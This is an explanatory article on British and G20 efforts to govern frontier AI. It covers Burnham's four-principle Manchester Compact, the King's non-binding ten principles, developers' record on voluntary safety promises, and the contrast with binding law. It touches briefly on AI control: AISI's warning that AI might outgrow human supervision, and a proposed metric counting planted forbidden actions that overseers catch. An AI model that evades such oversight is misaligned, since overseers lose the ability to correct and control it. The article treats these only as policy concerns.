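Metreweli told the forum that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a global agreement on what she called "AI for Good". The agreement is still only a proposal, for which Burnham has put forward four principles. The day before she spoke, King Charles and technology executives unveiled ten principles of their own, which no company has signed and nobody enforces. Metreweli argued that developers should act responsibly without waiting for a law. Developers have kept some of their earlier voluntary promises and broken or delayed others.

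### What a G20 presidency can do

The G20 is made up of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. It has no founding treaty and no permanent staff, so the country that holds the presidency sets the agenda, chairs the meetings and drafts the statements. Britain takes over at the Miami summit on 14 and 15 December 2026. It will host its own summit in Manchester the following November, according to Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*

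The presidency cannot bind anyone. Leaders normally adopt statements by consensus, which lets each member weaken the wording, and no court enforces the result. Members can also stay away, as the United States did when it boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025 and the other members adopted a declaration without it.

According to a Politico analysis reported by the Greek news site Enikos, Burnham hopes to follow the example of Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the G20, who used it to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crash. At Brown's London summit in April 2009, leaders set up the Financial Stability Board to coordinate and monitor reforms. A committee of central bankers and regulators in Basel wrote detailed standards for how much capital banks must hold. The G20 statement mattered because governments put these standards into national law and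 regulators eventually made banks obey them. The committee published assessments of how well each country had adopted the standards.

Leaders at the same summit threatened tax havens with sanctions if they would not share information about bank accounts, and many havens signed treaties in response. The economists Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman found in 2014 that tax evaders moved their money to havens that had no treaty with their home country instead of bringing it home. An AI agreement that left out one country with capable developers could fail in a similar way. Metreweli made the same point in Doha, according to Newsday: "A model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere."

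The G20 already has AI principles, which its members, including the United States and China, endorsed in 2019. They were taken from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. A G20 leaders' declaration also followed the OECD's text, according to the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2024). The principles call for AI to be human-centred, transparent and accountable, but set no tests or deadlines, so it is hard to show that any developer has broken them.

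### The Manchester Compact

At the Liaison Committee on 30 November, Burnham read out part of a letter from AISI. The institute warned that, on the current path, AI might outgrow people's ability to supervise and control it, but stressed that this was very uncertain. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP who questioned the prime minister at the session, published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

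Burnham called his proposed agreement the Manchester Compact. It has four principles:

- **Control:** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- **Transparency:** developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent verification:** outside experts check how developers manage the risks, possibly working inside the laboratories.
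- **AI for good:** developers build for useful purposes and keep their models away from people who would misuse them.

Metreweli called the whole agreement "AI for Good", but in Burnham's version that is only the fourth principle. It is the hardest principle to reconcile with open-weight models, because a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot choose who uses them.

Burnham said he had drawn on conversations with the AI laboratories, where some people had told him that governments needed to intervene. The Prime Minister's Office reported in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend. Byrne asked whether the companies would accept such principles, since Anthropic had just removed much of the evidence from METR's assessment of its research.

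AISI is due to publish proposed standards before the Miami summit, and Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. But the compact is "not an agreed pact", according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The Manchester summit is nearly a year away, and Burnham accepted that governments might have to introduce safeguards sooner, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

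### The King's ten principles

The King's principles began with a private meeting in September at Dumfries House, a Scottish estate where his charity is based. The guests included Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar and Britain's AI minister. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that hosts discussions of international affairs, then worked confidentially with participants on the text. It published the principles on 4 December, when the King held a reception at Buckingham Palace.

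These are the main points, as summarised by Constantin (2026), in *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*:

- AI is an essential engine of human progress.
- It must serve people and the environment.
- Caution at the frontier is common sense.
- Nobody should hold power over AI without being accountable for it.
- Humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest.
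- The principles apply to the physical world as well as the digital one.
- AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design.
- People should share its benefits and burdens fairly.
- It can and should create more fulfilling work.
- It can and should widen access to education for young and disadvantaged people.

Some headlines said that companies had agreed to the principles. Ghana's *New Statesman* reported in *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026) that Nvidia, Google and Microsoft had agreed to them. Ditchley said only that people from those companies, and from OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, were among those who had worked on the text. Faisal (2026) wrote in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* that there is no list of signatories. Ditchley did not name Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer.

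Nobody checks compliance either. Newspapers nicknamed the text the King's "Machina Carta", but Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) points out that it creates no laws and carries no penalties. Magna Carta was tougher on paper, because it allowed 25 barons to seize King John's castles if he broke his word.

The wording would make compliance hard to judge in any case. Anthropic's removal of evidence from METR's report might look like a breach of the transparency principle, but the company could reply that caution required it to keep research methods from rivals. Ditchley says it did not intend the principles as a system of regulation. They are useful in practice because critics can quote them when a company behaves badly.

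### Whether developers keep voluntary promises

Metreweli saw the King's principles and Burnham's plan as responses to the same problem. She said both men recognised that "regulation will lag the exponential development of this technology". Developers, she said, should therefore not "wait to be compelled, but ... develop an adaptive moral framework".

She is right about the lag. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, and could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. But her conclusion depends on developers keeping their promises when no law requires them to, and there is already some evidence on whether they do.

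At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, later joined by four more, promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Each framework had to explain which risks the company would consider intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025, so about 60% of the signatories had done the most basic and visible part of what they promised. xAI published only a draft by the deadline and finished its framework in August.

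Publishing a framework does not guarantee that a company will act as it describes. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a safety report on the model. Sixty British politicians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. In April 2025, OpenAI changed its own framework so that it could relax some safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without similar protection.

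The pattern was similar in the United States. Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on their promises to the Biden White House, using what the companies had disclosed. The average score was about 50%, but only 17% for protecting model weights from theft, although companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. The G7 group of rich democracies had also issued a voluntary code of conduct for developers in October 2023, according to Hogan Lovells, a law firm. Twenty organisations later wrote their own reports on how they followed it.

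Competition can stop developers from acting on good intentions. In an invented example, two developers each decide whether to delay a new model for four weeks of outside testing. The table shows their profits.

| | B waits | B releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A £100m, B £100m | A £60m, B £130m |
| A releases at once | A £130m, B £60m | A £90m, B £90m |

A earns £30 million more by releasing at once, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both skip the test and earn £90 million each, although they would have earned £100 million each if both had waited. A fine of more than £30 million for skipping the test would make waiting the better choice for both.

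Real companies also worry about their reputation, lawsuits and losing staff. OpenAI cancelled Astra 6.1 in September although no law required it to. Voluntary promises work best when they are easy to keep or when breaking them would be embarrassing. They have spread some useful habits, such as publishing safety reports. But they offer weak protection in the case Metreweli worries about most, when a company is close to a major advance and believes a rival is too.

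### What binding law adds

Since January 2026, California has required large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each company writes its own framework and can update it as models change, so the law goes out of date less quickly. The state can fine a company for breaking its framework, which turns a promise like those made in Seoul into a legal duty. However, a company can write an undemanding framework. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025.

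The size of the fine matters too. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which would not change either developer's decision in the example. The EU's maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover, or £30 million for a company with a turnover of £1 billion and £600 million for one with £20 billion.

Binding law can also be delayed. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, though it still has to obey the act.

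Metreweli's argument supports asking developers to act now, while parliaments work on rules that will take years. She did not say that governments should avoid legislating, and her argument is not a reason to rely on requests alone.

### Where British law stands

Britain has no general AI law. Existing regulators apply rules on subjects such as data protection and product safety. In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation" for the developers of the most powerful models, but it has not introduced a bill to create it. In September 2026 a government spokesperson acknowledged that the current rules might not remain adequate as AI improved, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026).

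Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called that month for a comprehensive AI law, with stricter duties for riskier systems. In its November reply, the government emphasised the role of existing regulators. Burnham then told MPs that international principles should come before a national law, and gave no timetable for one.

The day after Metreweli's speech, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that Britain might pass an AI law and find it had "lost access to the frontier models" as a result. He also opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could*. Metreweli had asked for such tests to become normal, which is compatible with Reynolds's position only if developers agree to them voluntarily.

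Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The evidence on whether developers would leave is thin. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. Britain had no frontier AI law, so its 7% must have other causes. If those causes apply equally in the EU, the EU's additional rules explain the delay or withholding of about four releases in every hundred. That effect is modest unless those four include the models that defenders most need. Britain is also a smaller market than the EU, so a developer would lose less by staying away.

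AISI lost early access to some American models in September, though no British law had prompted the loss. Avoiding legislation therefore does not guarantee access, but officials told The Guardian they feared a new regulator would put access at risk again.

Smith's article is mainly about a clause the government added to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October. By her account, it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. A developer could fall under the law if, for example, an energy company relied on its model. Smith objects that the government introduced such broad powers too late for proper scrutiny, and that Britain depends on quick access to foreign models to find flaws in its own software. Parliament had not passed the bill by the end of November. Reynolds's interview suggests that ministers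 would be reluctant to use the clause even if it survives.

The rest of the bill is less controversial. It would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and also cover data centres. The bill leaves out the government's own services, which is awkward after the attack on the DWP. The government has promised to review whether they should follow the same rules.

### Washington's position

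The Trump administration opposes giving international bodies authority over AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the United Nations in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of the technology. The CIA director, John Ratcliffe, gave a milder reply to Metreweli on the day of her speech. Speaking in California, he said AI "can do amazing things" and had to be "properly directed for the right things", according to Gulf News' *Could AI escape human control?*

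*G20 USA The Miami Summit* (Global Governance Media, 2026) lists the American presidency's own AI theme as supporting "super intelligence and digital innovation that benefits everyone". But Washington has agreed to exchange warnings about AI incidents with China, and Burnham pointed out that "guardrails" is Trump's own word. Incident reporting is therefore probably the easiest of Burnham's principles for the Americans to accept. It would be much harder for them to accept a duty to let foreign testers see American models first.

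Ministers presented Britain in September as an "honest broker", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. That role is difficult because the government has not settled its own policy. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported in October that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. Some people outside government want to go well beyond testing. Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, said on the same BBC programme as Reynolds that companies should pause training new AI models.

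### What a G20 text would need

A G20 text would change what developers do only if it were specific enough for an outsider to tell whether a company had complied. Each of Burnham's four principles could become a duty that specific, but each would meet resistance.

| Principle | A version outsiders could check | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Developers publish how many planted, forbidden actions their overseers caught | A low score would embarrass the company and help attackers |
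| Transparency | Developers report serious incidents to their government within 24 hours | Governments may not pass the reports on |
| Independent verification | Outside testers get a version without safeguards four weeks before release | Washington may insist on going first |
| AI for good | Outsiders test an open-weight model before the developer publishes the weights | Beijing may refuse foreign testers |

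The text would also have to specify which models it covers, and governments would have to promise to write the duties into national law by a set date. Someone would have to publish which countries had done so, as the Basel committee does for banking. AISI and its foreign counterparts have the expertise to assess developers, but an institute that depends on a company's goodwill for access may hesitate to report publicly that the company has fallen short.

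Regular revision would deal with Metreweli's worry about lag. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, lets its members tighten limits on chemicals already covered without negotiating a new treaty. An AI agreement could likewise keep the duty to test fixed and let technical experts update the tests every few months.

Most of this detail would probably be lost if all the members had to agree. Burnham could instead seek a stricter agreement among fewer countries, which Enikos describes as a "coalition of the willing". Without the United States and China, the coalition would include few frontier developers, but its members could still refuse to let companies sell untested models to their citizens or governments. Companies shut out of the EU, Britain, Japan and Canada would lose a lot of revenue. That threat would influence companies that sell access to their models, but it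 would do little about an open-weight model that anyone can download from abroad.
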